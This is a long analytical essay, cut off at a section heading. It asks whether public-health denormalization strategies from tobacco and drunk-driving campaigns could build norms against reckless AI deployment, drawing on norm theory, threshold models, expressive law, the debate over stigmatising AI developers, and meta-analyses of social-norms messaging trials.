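# Public health denormalization campaigns and norms against reckless AI deployment

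## What denormalization is and what it would mean for AI

Denormalization is a public health strategy that tries to change behaviour by changing what people regard as normal. Campaigners try to make a practice seem less common, less acceptable or both, so that fewer people take it up and more give it up. The term is used mainly in tobacco control. The philosopher Voigt recounts in *If you smoke, you stink* (2013) that health authorities in North America and Europe wrote the strategy into their anti-smoking plans and that the World Health Organization endorsed it. Campaigners against drunk driving had much the same aim, but mostly didn't use the word. Smoking and drunk driving have both declined since, which raises the question of whether similar campaigns could make reckless AI deployment unacceptable to the public and to the people who build AI.

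In the mid-1960s, 42% of American adults smoked. By 2025, 9% did, according to *America finally crushed smoking* (Stobbe, 2026). The preliminary official estimate in *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) is 9.1%. Over those sixty years, governments taxed cigarettes, restricted where people could smoke and paid for education campaigns, while smoking in public became less acceptable. Stobbe attributes the decline to the combination of these changes and higher prices.

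Drunk driving fell less far. In 1982, 48% of US traffic deaths happened in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, according to the National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving*. In 2024 the share was 30%, or 11,904 deaths, according to *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) spread across the country in 1981 as volunteers picketed state capitols for new laws, and in 1984 a federal law set a minimum drinking age of 21. In 1988 Harvard's public health school persuaded television networks and Hollywood studios to promote the "designated driver", the member of a group who stays sober and drives the others home. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Harvard Alcohol Project* describes that campaign as an attempt to shift social norms through mass communication.

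National trends cover a whole population for decades, but taxes, laws and norms all changed over that time. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health concedes that its own campaign had no unexposed group for comparison. Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, but often only on a small choice and for a short time. Surveys record what people say they approve of, which may differ from what they do. Anyone who pools these kinds of evidence will credit the campaigns with more than any one kind supports.

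### Norms and the people who hold them

A social norm is a rule that people follow because they believe others in their group follow it and expect them to. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Bicchieri (2014) distinguishes social norms from laws and moral rules. The state sets out laws explicitly and attaches formal penalties, while social norms are mostly unspoken and people enforce them with praise, reputation, ridicule and ostracism. People follow a moral rule whatever others do, but they follow a social norm on condition that others follow it too. In Bicchieri's example, "nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse for skipping one's dues, but no one accepts "my fellow soldiers did it" as an excuse for murdering prisoners. The limit on a driver's blood alcohol is a law, but when a host takes a drunken guest's car keys and the other guests back her up, they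 are enforcing a social norm.

Bicchieri adds that people's private convictions predict their behaviour poorly, and that their beliefs about what their group thinks predict it better. If that is right, a campaign can work without converting every smoker, by changing what smokers believe other people think of smoking. It can also fail when most people privately agree with it but each assumes the others don't.

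Such beliefs are of two kinds. A descriptive norm is what people believe others do, and they are often badly wrong about it. Among 15-year-olds in England who smoked regularly, 81% thought that at least half of their age group smoked, but only 6% of boys and 7% of girls did. Hanley-Jones, Letcher and Wood (2019), in *The profound effects of the denormalisation of smoking*, cite that survey as one of many with the same pattern. Campaigners in Montana tried to correct the mistake with the slogan "Most of Us are Tobacco Free". An injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of. A driver who has been drinking and expects his friends to object if he drives is responding to an injunctive norm, even if he thinks that plenty of people drive home drunk.

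The two can change separately from each other and from behaviour. East, Hitchman and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015*, followed 23,831 daily smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They expected to find smoking increasingly denormalized, but the proportion whose closest friends mostly smoked barely changed, from 56% to 55%. The proportion who agreed that society disapproves of smoking rose from 83% in 2002 to 87% in 2006–2007, then fell to 78% by the last survey round. Agreement that "people important to you" think you should not smoke fell from 89% to 82%. Smoking rates fell in all four countries throughout the period.

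By contrast, a team at UC San Diego reported in June 2026 that American support for restricting smoking in public places rose steadily between 1992 and 2022, in surveys with 1.5 million respondents. The findings are compatible because one team asked daily smokers what they thought other people felt, while the other asked the general public which rules it wanted. Selection may also play a part, since the people who felt the disapproval most strongly may have quit and so left the pool of daily smokers. East and colleagues leave the explanation open. A claim that a norm changed is incomplete unless it specifies whose beliefs changed, and about what.

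That is why the reference group matters, meaning the people whose conduct and approval count for someone deciding what to do. For a driver leaving a party, that group is the friends in the room more than the nation. For a smoker, it may be mostly other smokers. Voigt cites an analysis of one long-running American study in which social ties between smokers and non-smokers declined between 1971 and 2003, leaving fewer friendships through which wider disapproval could reach smokers. An engineer at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may likewise care far more about what colleagues and researchers at rival companies think than about an opinion poll.

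Stigma is disapproval of a person or group as well as of an act. The sociologist Erving Goffman, whose 1963 book is the classic treatment, wrote that a stigmatized person is reduced in others' minds to "a tainted, discounted" one. An employer who bans smoking in the office disapproves of an act, but one who refuses to hire anyone who smokes, even at home, disapproves of the person. Similarly, friends can condemn one drunken drive home, or they can still treat the man as "a drunk driver" years after he last did it.

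Scholars disagree about how far denormalization can avoid stigma. The legal scholar Scott Burris, whom Voigt quotes, holds that campaigners can make smoking "undesirable, unglamorous, uncool" without degrading smokers. Voigt doubts that the line is so easy to draw. She cites Anne Lavack's definition, written for Health Canada, of denormalization as reinforcing the idea that tobacco use "is not (and should not be)" a mainstream activity. Martha Nussbaum considers it typical of stigma to call something abnormal in both these senses, uncommon and improper. This overlap is real, but it does not show that denormalization and stigma are the same, because people regularly call an act both rare and wrong without condemning everyone who has ever done it.

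### California's strategy

California made norm change the centre of its anti-smoking programme. In 1988 its voters approved Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and set aside 5 cents of that for tobacco control. Ten years later the state's health department explained that the programme aimed to influence smokers and potential smokers indirectly, by creating a social and legal climate in which tobacco becomes "less desirable, less acceptable, and less accessible". The California Department of Public Health's *Welcome to the California Tobacco Control Program* still gives the goal in those words.

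Health education tells individual smokers that cigarettes cause cancer and relies on them to act on that knowledge. California's tobacco control programme instead tried to change the smoker's surroundings. *California Campaign Slams Smoking; Lung Ca Rates Fall*, in Oncology News International, reported that Gregory Oliva, of the state's tobacco control section, told a cancer congress, "We decided not to focus on individual behavior change." He argued that helping people to quit makes change "one person at a time", while policy lasts and alters how everyone sees tobacco. He somewhat overstated the break with the individual approach, since the programme also ran a telephone help line for quitters. Help with quitting is one of its four priority areas today, alongside limiting tobacco promotion, reducing exposure to secondhand smoke and making tobacco harder to get.

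The state paid for an aggressive media campaign while local activists pressed towns and counties for no-smoking rules. Once about 100 local jurisdictions had them, the activists could take on the tobacco lobby in the state capital. Bars were harder. Before the state passed what UC San Diego calls the world's first smoke-free bar law, the programme ran advertisements in which bar workers described their own experience, and it sought support from bar owners and staff. Friendlier attitudes toward smoke-free bars made the law possible, and the law then took smoking out of sight in one of the places where it had seemed most natural.

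The word "accessible" shows that law was part of the strategy from the start. This makes it harder to credit California's results to norms alone, and a campaign that relied on disapproval without rules would copy only part of the programme.

### Four possible targets

Campaigners who want to make a practice unacceptable have to decide whether to direct disapproval at the user, the act, a particular company or a whole industry. Public health campaigns have differed in their targets.

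Britain's National Health Service targeted smokers themselves. Voigt describes one of its advertisements, in which a young woman in a bar exchanges glances with a man across the room. He comes over, leans in, looks disgusted and makes an excuse to leave. The last shot shows her alone with a cigarette, looking puzzled, above the caption "If you smoke, you stink". The advertisement relies entirely on the prospect of rejection and contains no information about health.

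MADD targeted the act of drunk driving. The group began as Mothers Against Drunk Drivers and changed the last word to "Driving" in July 1984 to show that it was, in its words, "against the action, not the person". A year later it revised its mission to establishing a public conviction that impaired driving is "unacceptable and criminal". The separation has limits, since police arrest drivers and courts convict them. Harvard's designated driver campaign targeted the same act with a gentler message and offered an alternative, in which a group of friends could keep drinking in moderation if one of them abstained and drove. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health attributes the campaign's success partly to how little it asked of people and partly to the fact that no economic interest opposed it.

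The American "truth" campaign targeted tobacco companies. One advertisement shows body bags surrounding the headquarters of a major cigarette maker, and another shows someone approaching a tobacco company's marketing director with a lie detector. California targeted the industry as a whole. "We've always demonized the industry and not the smoker," Oliva said, according to Oncology News International, and the state's 1998 document describes smokers as the industry's victims. Both campaigns are examples of industry denormalization, which directs disapproval at companies' conduct and not at their customers. With tobacco, it mattered little whether the target was one company or all of them, because the "truth" advertisements used a single headquarters to accuse the whole industry, and no cigarette maker had a safe cigarette to offer as a contrast.

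### Reckless deployment

Reckless deployment means releasing or using an AI system despite a known, serious and unaddressed risk, or without checks that were promised or that peers treat as the minimum. It could cover acts such as these:

- A developer announces that it will test every new model for a dangerous ability, then releases one before the tests are finished.
- A frontier developer puts a model on sale without a safety report, the document about a model's tests and risks that developers also call a system card or model card, although its competitors publish one.
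- A company's own staff find that its chatbot encourages suicidal users, and the company leaves it running unchanged because a fix would delay a product launch.
- A hospital lets a system decide which patients to see first and drops the doctor's review that the supplier's instructions require.

The hospital is on the list because deployment includes use, and a customer can carelessly use a system that was carefully developed. Most AI use falls well outside the definition. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a proof is not deploying AI recklessly, and neither is a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it in the laboratory until the promised tests are done. Some people object to AI use in general, or to the development of powerful models as such. Those are separate objections, so evidence that the public dislikes AI is not evidence of a norm against releasing it carelessly.

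Drunk driving is the closer parallel in this respect. California wanted to make tobacco itself undesirable, whereas Harvard's campaigners objected only to drunk driving, not to alcohol or cars. Drunk driving also has a numerical legal limit, which reckless deployment lacks. Every American state makes it illegal to drive at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per decilitre, and Utah sets the limit at 0.05, according to NHTSA. No comparable measurement can establish that a company knew of a serious risk or did too little about it. It is easier to check whether a company kept its promises, if they are public and specific. Observers can also compare its conduct with the standard its peers set, but that standard shifts with their behaviour. If most frontier developers stopped publishing safety reports, a missing report would no longer fall below the minimum. Part of the definition therefore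 rests on a descriptive norm, and a campaign would have to defend that norm as well as appeal to it.

The choice of target is different for AI releases than for smoking. Disapproval of users would mostly fall on people who have no say in when a model is released and seldom know how its maker tested it. Disapproval of reckless release would apply to any organisation that skipped a promised test, whatever its reputation. A campaign against one company could point to a more careful rival, which tobacco campaigners could not do. A campaign against the whole industry would lose that advantage, because it would blame companies that finished their tests as much as those that did not. Some advocates would go further and stigmatise the people who develop AI, which would affect an engineer who argued for delaying a release as well as the manager who overruled her.

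## Theories of norm change and the argument for stigmatising AI developers

Anyone who proposes to stigmatise AI developers assumes that disapproval would change what they do. Whether that is true depends on why they act as they do now. An engineer who helps with a reckless release may be acting on what she expects of her colleagues, misjudging what they think, waiting for someone else to object, or taking her cue from the law. Philosophers, sociologists and legal scholars have developed each of these explanations, mostly without AI in mind. A campaign that suits one explanation can fail if another is true.

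### Preferences that depend on other people

Bicchieri, in *Diagnosing Norms*, a chapter of her book *Norms in the Wild*, uses "prefer" to mean "choose, all things considered" rather than the usual "like more". Someone who adores chocolate but is allergic to it prefers vanilla in this sense. Similarly, an engineer can prefer to approve a release she thinks is reckless if her choice also depends on what the people around her do and expect.

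In Bicchieri's full definition, a person prefers to follow a social norm on condition that she believes most of her reference group follows it and most of the group thinks she ought to. Bicchieri calls these beliefs empirical and normative expectations, and they correspond to descriptive and injunctive norms.

Suppose a company's engineers have a rule never to approve a release before the promised tests are complete. An engineer whose manager is pressing her to sign considers whether most of her colleagues would refuse in her place, and whether they would think she should. If she believes both, she refuses. If she believes everyone else signs, she signs too, even if they all say nobody should. If she believes her colleagues refuse but wouldn't mind her signing, she is free to please her manager. Her own opinion of the tests may be the same in all three cases.

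Some conduct that looks like a norm has other causes. People carry umbrellas in the rain whether or not anyone else does, and Bicchieri calls such a shared habit a custom. If a team skips tests because its computing budget has run out, a bigger budget would help more than disapproval. Portfolio managers, by contrast, tend to make similar choices partly because losing money looks less foolish when everyone else has lost it too. A developer that skips a test because its rivals skip it would likewise look less foolish if the decision turned out badly.

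To tell these cases apart, Bicchieri suggests asking people what they would do if most of those around them behaved differently. Someone who would carry on regardless will not respond to changed expectations. She imagines two communities that marry off their daughters at puberty for similar practical reasons, but one also believes its religion requires it. Safe schools and payments to parents might persuade the community without that belief to stop, but she expects the religious duty to be much harder to overcome. An AI developer who believes that delay would lead to millions of deaths may feel a similar duty, and could lose friends because of their disapproval but still not delay any releases.

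### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group privately object to something but each believes that the others accept it. It sustains itself because people who keep quiet about their objections appear to the others to have none. For example, a manager at a meeting about a release date might ask whether anyone sees a problem. All ten engineers present do, but each sees nine calm faces, concludes that the others are satisfied, and says nothing.

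Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, list this idea among the explanations for why the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union were so unexpected. A related explanation is preference falsification, or publicly professing a view one does not hold.

A campaigner who finds a group in this state only has to make existing opinions visible, not change them, for instance with an anonymous poll whose results go to the whole staff. It matters that everyone knows the others have seen the results, because an engineer who learns privately that her colleagues object may still expect them to keep quiet. Bicchieri thinks television can change behaviour partly because viewers know that others like them are watching the same programme. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) recommends establishing this kind of common knowledge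 among AI developers about how much they would all lose from careless development and gain from careful development.

Publishing people's opinions only helps if they have misjudged one another. If eight of ten engineers are happy with the release date, the other two will learn from a poll that they are outnumbered. A campaigner therefore needs good surveys of AI staff to know whether publishing their opinions would help her.

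### A hundred engineers

People may fail to act on their opinions even when they know one another's opinions perfectly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have chosen each. His main example was a riot, which is safer to join once it is large, but he meant the model to also cover strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she does. Beyond it, the benefits of joining exceed the drawbacks for her, so it depends on her circumstances as well as her convictions. For example, Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

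Suppose the managers of a frontier developer with 100 engineers want to release a model despite a serious flaw that everyone knows about. Each engineer has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must refuse to work on the release before that engineer will refuse too. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one engineer at each. The engineer with threshold 0 refuses whatever anyone else does, which is enough for the engineer with threshold 1 to refuse. Those two refusals are enough for the engineer with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have refused.

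If the engineer whose threshold was 1 takes out a mortgage and now wants to see two colleagues refuse before she does, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. The engineer with threshold 0 still refuses, but nobody has a threshold of 1 any longer, so the other 99 carry on working.

A journalist might report a principled revolt at one company and a lone crank at the other, although the two staffs hold almost identical opinions. An outsider who sees 99 engineers at their desks therefore cannot infer that they approve of the release.

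The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the proportion who have refused by step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the proportion whose thresholds are *x* or lower. The people who have refused by the next step are exactly those whose thresholds the current proportion has reached:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because nobody else's threshold has been met. In the original company, *F*(1%) is 2%, so one refusal leads to another. After the change, *F*(1%) is 1%, so the process stops there.

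This fragility also appears when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people joined when the standard deviation was just below 12.2, and nearly all of them joined when it was just above. He then considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In about half of these crowds, at most one person would act, because the crowd happened to lack either someone with a threshold of 0 or someone with a threshold of 1. Two companies that recruited from the same universities could differ in the same way by chance.

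Friendship also affects who joins. Someone with a threshold of 50% will not join when 48 people out of 100 have done so. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and he gives friends double weight, he perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendship can also stop participation from spreading. When Granovetter and his colleagues simulated such ties in the crowd where everyone would otherwise have joined, the most common result for most of the settings they tried was a single participant.

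Macy and Evtushenko give a more extreme case, in which all 100 engineers feel strongly enough to refuse as soon as one colleague does. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody refuses, although on average they care far more than the engineers who all refused. A campaign that made everyone a little more indignant would not change this, but one person with secure finances and little fear of criticism could lead the whole group to refuse.

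However, real people do not follow thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko reran the model so that people sometimes acted slightly too early or too late and could change their minds. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, because an occasional early mover filled the gaps between thresholds. Groups with no instigator sometimes started acting by accident. The example of a single changed threshold is therefore better read as a warning against inferring opinions from conduct than as a forecast that one person's mortgage will decide whether a release goes ahead.

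Both papers rest on mathematics and simulation. Tipping has since been tested in laboratories, and *Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2024) cites results that put the committed minority needed for tipping at about 25% of a group. Neither model covers what happens after people refuse, and sixty refusals stop a release only if the managers cannot do without those sixty people.

### How a law can change expectations

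On 3 September 1967, Swedish drivers switched from the left side of the road to the right on government orders, and the change went smoothly. Bicchieri presumes this was because nobody wanted to stay on the left once they expected everyone else to be on the right. In *Expressive Law and Economics*, the legal scholar Cooter built a theory around such effects. He argues that a law, by expressing social values, can tip a system of norms from one equilibrium into another, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone. The law can thus create or destroy a norm without changing what anyone values.

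Suppose a law requires developers to publish a safety report with every new model. Before it passes, each developer expects its rivals to release models without reports and outsiders not to care. Afterwards, each expects most rivals to publish reports, and researchers and customers to object if it doesn't publish its own. A company that was willing to publish if others did now has a reason to, even if nobody has been fined. Laws that require people to clean up after their dogs seem to work this way, since most owners obey them even though the authorities rarely enforce them.

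Cooter adds that a law can change individual values. A person internalises a norm when she makes it a moral commitment, so that breaking it carries a psychological penalty. He thinks a rational person will do this when the commitment benefits her even by the standards she held before. For example, an engineer known for never approving an untested model might gain other researchers' trust and value it more than the releases she has to turn down.

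*Expressive Law* sets out the hypothesis that law has its largest effects by coordinating people, more than by deterring or educating them. Rasmusen, a professor of business economics who reviewed two books on the subject, concludes instead that coercion seems to dominate law, directly or by supporting norms that people have internalised. He still accepts that a considerable part of law serves coordination and expression. The same disagreement arises over drunk driving, where some researchers credit deterrence with creating the norm against it.

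A law's effect depends heavily on what the people subject to it want. When Sweden switched to driving on the right, a driver had nothing to gain by being the only one on the left. But a developer that skips a month of testing while its rivals finish theirs may gain a month's lead, and an announcement alone will not remove that temptation. Laws can also make a forbidden thing more attractive. Bicchieri quotes Montaigne's complaint that French laws reserving turbot, velvet and gold lace for princes only made other people want them more. A law that described a certain kind of model as too powerful for ordinary companies might similarly make it more appealing.

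### Miller's case for a moral backlash

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues for directing moral disapproval at AI developers. In a 2023 essay he predicted that a public backlash would probably delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He took no position at that point on whether the delay would be good. He expected the backlash to start with anger over lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence, and then to spread by association to everyone who worked with the industry.

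Miller argues that stigma would hinder AI development in four ways. Talented people would leave a disreputable career for computer security or games. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing and legal services would withdraw. Governments would find it easier to pass laws and sign treaties, as they did against chemical weapons after the First World War and against human cloning in the 1990s. He considers AI researchers unusually vulnerable because they are used to prestige and have little experience of being hated.

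In later comments, Miller recommended what he had earlier predicted. He argued that campaigners should call the people who lead, staff and fund AGI development reckless and evil, because moral judgements typically attach to people as well as to acts or to abstract forces such as competition. In his view, a parent who calmly discusses the technical errors of someone endangering her child will not convince anyone that the danger is real. Miller rejects violence and wants to give those who leave and reveal what they saw inside a way to redeem themselves. He also thinks stigma could work very quickly, without waiting for legislation.

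Two of the four explanations support parts of Miller's argument. If law can tip expectations and disapproval makes legislators willing to pass it, stigma and regulation can reinforce each other, as he says. Conditional preferences also make his claim about talent plausible, but only if AI researchers care what their critics think. He imagines spouses, parents and landlords turning against them, which would be hard to ignore. But an engineer who lives, works and socialises with other engineers may hear little disapproval, just as smokers with fewer non-smoking friends heard less of it.

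The threshold model raises a problem that Miller does not address. The engineers most sensitive to moral criticism would probably resign first, and they are also the most likely to have low thresholds for refusing a reckless release. If the two engineers with thresholds 0 and 1 leave the original company, the remaining 98 have thresholds from 2 to 99 and none of them refuses. Resignations would slow the company only if it could not replace the people who left, and the resignations could make its releases more careless in the meantime.

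Miller's confidence about speed is also hard to assess. Baronchelli argues that AI develops much faster than norms usually form. He adds that when a norm emerges without a central authority, several alternatives may compete for a long time before one suddenly wins. The winner need not be the best. A backlash could come suddenly and still produce the wrong rule, for instance by stigmatising sexual chatbots but not untested models.

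### Baum's measures for motivating researchers

Seth Baum wants to change the same people's behaviour, but he starts with what would make them willing to change. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures, which constrain or reward researchers from outside, from intrinsic measures, which make them want to build beneficial AI. Most earlier proposals were extrinsic. Baum argues that intrinsic measures matter at least as much and can determine whether extrinsic ones succeed. He uses the dog owners as an example of people following a rule willingly. His contrasting example is a constitutional ban on burning the American flag, which some people believe would lead to more burnings, in protest against the ban.

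Baum's intrinsic measures include cultivating norms within AI communities, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, and framing messages so that beneficial AI appeals to them. He also includes stigma, but would apply it to AI that is not beneficial, whereas Miller would apply it to the people who build it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises more of Baum's ideas. One is to treat researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and to reassure them that safety does not threaten their jobs. Another is to have researchers say publicly that they care about safe AI and then remind them when they fall short. Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of contradicting themselves, may lead them to adopt the view they professed.

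These measures fit the theory of conditional preferences well. When respected researchers describe at a conference the releases they delayed, everyone present learns that delay happens and that colleagues they admire approve of it. Bicchieri recounts a similar case from a training course. In a village where people believed a mother's first milk was dirty, the chief's wife breastfed her children from birth, the children seemed healthy, and other mothers copied her. This is an anecdote, but it shows why the messenger's standing matters. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) likewise urges scientists to develop ethical norms for AI research, and to use and draw attention to the developers who follow them.

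Baum had little research on AI communities to draw on and took many of his examples from other fields, such as environmental protection. His approach also depends on who the reference group is. Norms among academics will not restrain a release if the managers who approve it look to investors and rival executives. Public commitments are weak when the pledge is vague enough for everyone to sign, because few actions would clearly contradict it.

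### Objections and replies

Some of Miller's critics argue that a small minority that calls the majority evil may only alienate it, and they compare AI developers with meat eaters. In parts of India where most people are vegetarian, disapproval does seem to deter people from eating meat. Where most people eat meat, onlookers who hear an activist call meat eaters evil have to decide which side is the villain, and they may well choose the activist. On this view, a movement with 1% support should use its credibility to recruit, and can risk harsh judgements only when it has nearly won.

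Miller replies that most people are already seriously worried about AI but do not know that they are the majority. This is a claim of pluralistic ignorance, and polls showing that people are worried are not enough to support it. A majority of the people whose opinion developers care about must condemn what developers do, not just feel uneasy about it. Even then, the obvious remedy is to publicise the majority's opinion. Calling anyone evil adds nothing to that, and it could make moderate people less willing to say that they agree.

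The critics add that the public relies on AI scientists, and even on company chiefs, to judge whether the danger is real, as it once relied on doctors about cigarettes. The campaign could lose its best witnesses by insulting them. After someone brought up a Nazi war criminal in one of these arguments, an OpenAI researcher who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, doubted that the tactic would work. The researcher said it gave no incentive to talk to the people using it. This was one person's reaction, but Miller's plan relies on people in that position.

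Other critics accept the use of stigma but disagree about who should face it. They would blame the people responsible for building AGI and spare those only associated with the field, such as self-driving car engineers. Miller largely agreed when a critic raised this with him, and wished for better words to separate the two groups. But the strategy in his 2023 essay relied on disapproval spreading to suppliers, accountants and landlords, and he has dismissed safety work inside AGI companies as performance. If disapproval has to spread to work, campaigners cannot easily limit it to the people responsible for building AGI.

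The theory of conditional preferences favours a narrow target for stigma. An engineer can follow the rule "do not release a model before the promised tests are complete" and remain in good standing. If critics condemn her whether or not she follows it, she gains nothing with them by following it and can satisfy them only by resigning. A similar argument counts against condemning people rather than their work. Miller's critics say that calling people evil stops them from changing their minds gradually, as people usually do. He accepts that it polarises, but answers that ten years of polite persuasion inside the companies have failed. His answer is weaker because no one knows how the companies would have behaved without that persuasion.

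Condemning the whole industry could even weaken the norm that campaigners want. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* warns that needlessly adversarial talk about AI development may become self-fulfilling. If campaigners convince every developer that all its rivals are cutting corners, each will believe that careful release is not what its peers do, and will have an excuse to cut corners too.

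The hardest objection to answer is that profit and military advantage may outweigh stigma. Pornography is stigmatised, yet the industry thrives and employs many talented people, and AI promises far larger profits. Governments may come to see advanced AI as essential to national security. AI is also easier to develop discreetly than nuclear technology or risky genetic engineering, which require controlled materials or specialised laboratories. Miller replies that the benefits of AGI are speculative, and that the public would stop believing in them if it came to see the work as wicked. He cites behaviour genetics and intelligence research, which he thinks also promised a great deal before stigma slowed them. However, neither field offered investors or armies rewards as large as those they expect from AI.

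In a riot, each person who joins makes joining safer for the next. Resignations from an AI company may instead make further resignations less likely, because each one gives the company a reason to pay its remaining staff more. Similarly, falling share prices tempt investors to buy, and Miller concedes that a few would. For stigma to spread through the industry, the shame of staying has to grow faster than the reward for it. Each government would have to believe that its rivals were also holding back, which would require agreements they could verify. Miller has argued that American companies could simply stop because no other country was a serious competitor, but Chinese developers are now close behind.

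## Experiments on norm messages, committed minorities and morally disputed work

Whether disapproval would restrain AI developers depends on how people respond when their beliefs about others change. Experimenters can test this directly by trying to change those beliefs in randomly chosen participants and leaving the rest alone. Any later difference in behaviour between the two groups comes from the treatment or from chance, not from taxes, laws or an ageing population. However, most participants are people who are easy to recruit, and few face pressures like those on an AI engineer.

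### Messages about what other people do

College students tend to overestimate how much their peers drink. A social norms marketing campaign surveys students and publicises the true figures, in the hope that those who drink to keep up with their peers will drink less. DeJong, Schneider and colleagues (2006), in *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns*, randomly assigned 18 colleges and universities to run such a campaign or not. They surveyed 2,771 students at the start and 2,939 three years later. Compared with students at the other colleges, those at the campaign colleges thought their peers drank less and reported drinking less themselves, both at parties and over a whole week. Colleges that campaigned more intensively seemed to get larger effects. Changed beliefs about peers explained between 16% and 40% of the difference in drinking, depending on how the team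 measured it.

DeJong and colleagues (2009) then ran a second trial at 14 sites and published it under the same title, with the added words "A Replication Failure". This time the campaigns had no significant effect on drinking or on what students believed about it. The team wondered whether such campaigns work less well in towns with many places to buy alcohol. That is plausible, since students surrounded by bars would find it hard to believe a poster about moderate drinking. But because the students' beliefs didn't change, the second trial didn't test whether changing them would affect drinking.

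A smaller Belgian quasi-experiment, without random assignment, is more informative on that point. Van Roozendaal, Derickx and colleagues (2024), in *Process and outcome evaluation of a social norms approach intervention*, report that a campaign at Flemish universities corrected students' beliefs about their peers but did not significantly change drinking. Campaigns are also hard to confine to the people they are meant for. Moore, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *An exploratory cluster randomised trial*, report that in a trial in 50 Welsh halls of residence, 80% of students in the campaign halls saw the posters, but so did 43% in the halls that were supposed to have none. Only slightly more than half of the students found the messages credible. These figures are rough because only 15% of those invited answered the survey.

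Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues (2015), in *Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students*, reviewed the trials on student drinking and judged the effects too small to matter for policy. A college resembles a company in that its members see one another daily and an anonymous survey can show them what the others think. However, a company that deploys AI more cautiously could lose its market to competitors, and students who drink less face no such risk.

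The most thorough recent test covers health behaviour in general. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025) pooled 89 randomised trials of messages about diet, vaccination, cancer screening, alcohol and other matters, with 85,759 participants in total. A typical message told women in a London borough that seven in ten of their neighbours had attended cervical screening the year before.

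The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.14. To calculate *d*, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average outcomes by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.14 means that about 56% of the people who received a message behaved more healthily than the average person who received none, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

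Even this small effect may be a product of selective publication. Journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, and a small study can find a large one by chance. When small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they did here, other small studies probably found nothing and were never published. Papakonstantinou and colleagues corrected for this by averaging over several models of selective publication, and the estimate fell to 0.01, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.09. In 18 of the 89 trials, the result was slightly in the wrong direction, so the team could not rule out a boomerang effect, in which a message increases the behaviour it was meant to reduce.

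Other fields show a similar pattern. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals Evidence Against Social Comparison* reanalyzed 79 trials in which researchers told people how they compared with others. The original analysts had concluded that this worked, but the reanalysis found evidence against any effect. Chapman, Spence and colleagues (2026), in *Social Norms and Charitable Giving*, combined 113 samples totaling 100,469 people and found a modest correlation of 0.18 between norms and giving. They found it only in published studies that were not preregistered.

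### What the message trials leave open

A campaigner against reckless AI releases could fairly object that these trials tested something weaker than denormalization. Of the 89 health trials, 79 used only descriptive norm messages and four used only injunctive ones. Few checked whether recipients' beliefs had changed. Many sent or showed people a single letter or screen of text, and 34 measured the outcome immediately afterwards. Sarah Lynn Flecke, one of the researchers, told the University of Innsbruck that the result does not rule out social norms as a communication strategy, but she advised policymakers not to expect such messages to work.

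Researchers disagree about whether messages of disapproval would work better. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) ranks injunctive norms below descriptive ones as a target for changing behaviour. Chapman and colleagues found the reverse for charitable giving, which was most strongly associated with the approval of friends and family.

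A campaign can also tell people that a norm is changing, for instance that more and more developers now refuse to release untested models. *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026) analysed 79 studies of such messages about the environment. The overall effects were very small, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.10. Messages against a harmful practice had larger effects than messages in favour of a good one, and adding approval or disapproval to the facts also helped. Both findings would be encouraging for a campaign against recklessness. But messages about people in general had larger effects than messages about a specific group, which fits poorly with the view that an engineer is influenced mainly by her colleagues.

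The 13 health trials with medical staff most closely resemble the situation of AI engineers, because doctors are skilled employees whose decisions affect other people. Some English medical practices received a letter saying that 80% of practices had reduced or stabilised their antibiotic prescribing, while theirs was in the minority that had increased it. The letter had no measurable effect after a year. A trial with 5,055 prescribers found a *d* of 0.34 after two years, the most encouraging result among the large trials with professionals. After Papakonstantinou and colleagues corrected for selective publication, medical staff responded no better than anyone else. Being a professional evidently isn't enough to make someone receptive to a letter about their peers, even when no competitor gains from their restraint.

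### When a quarter of the group won't budge

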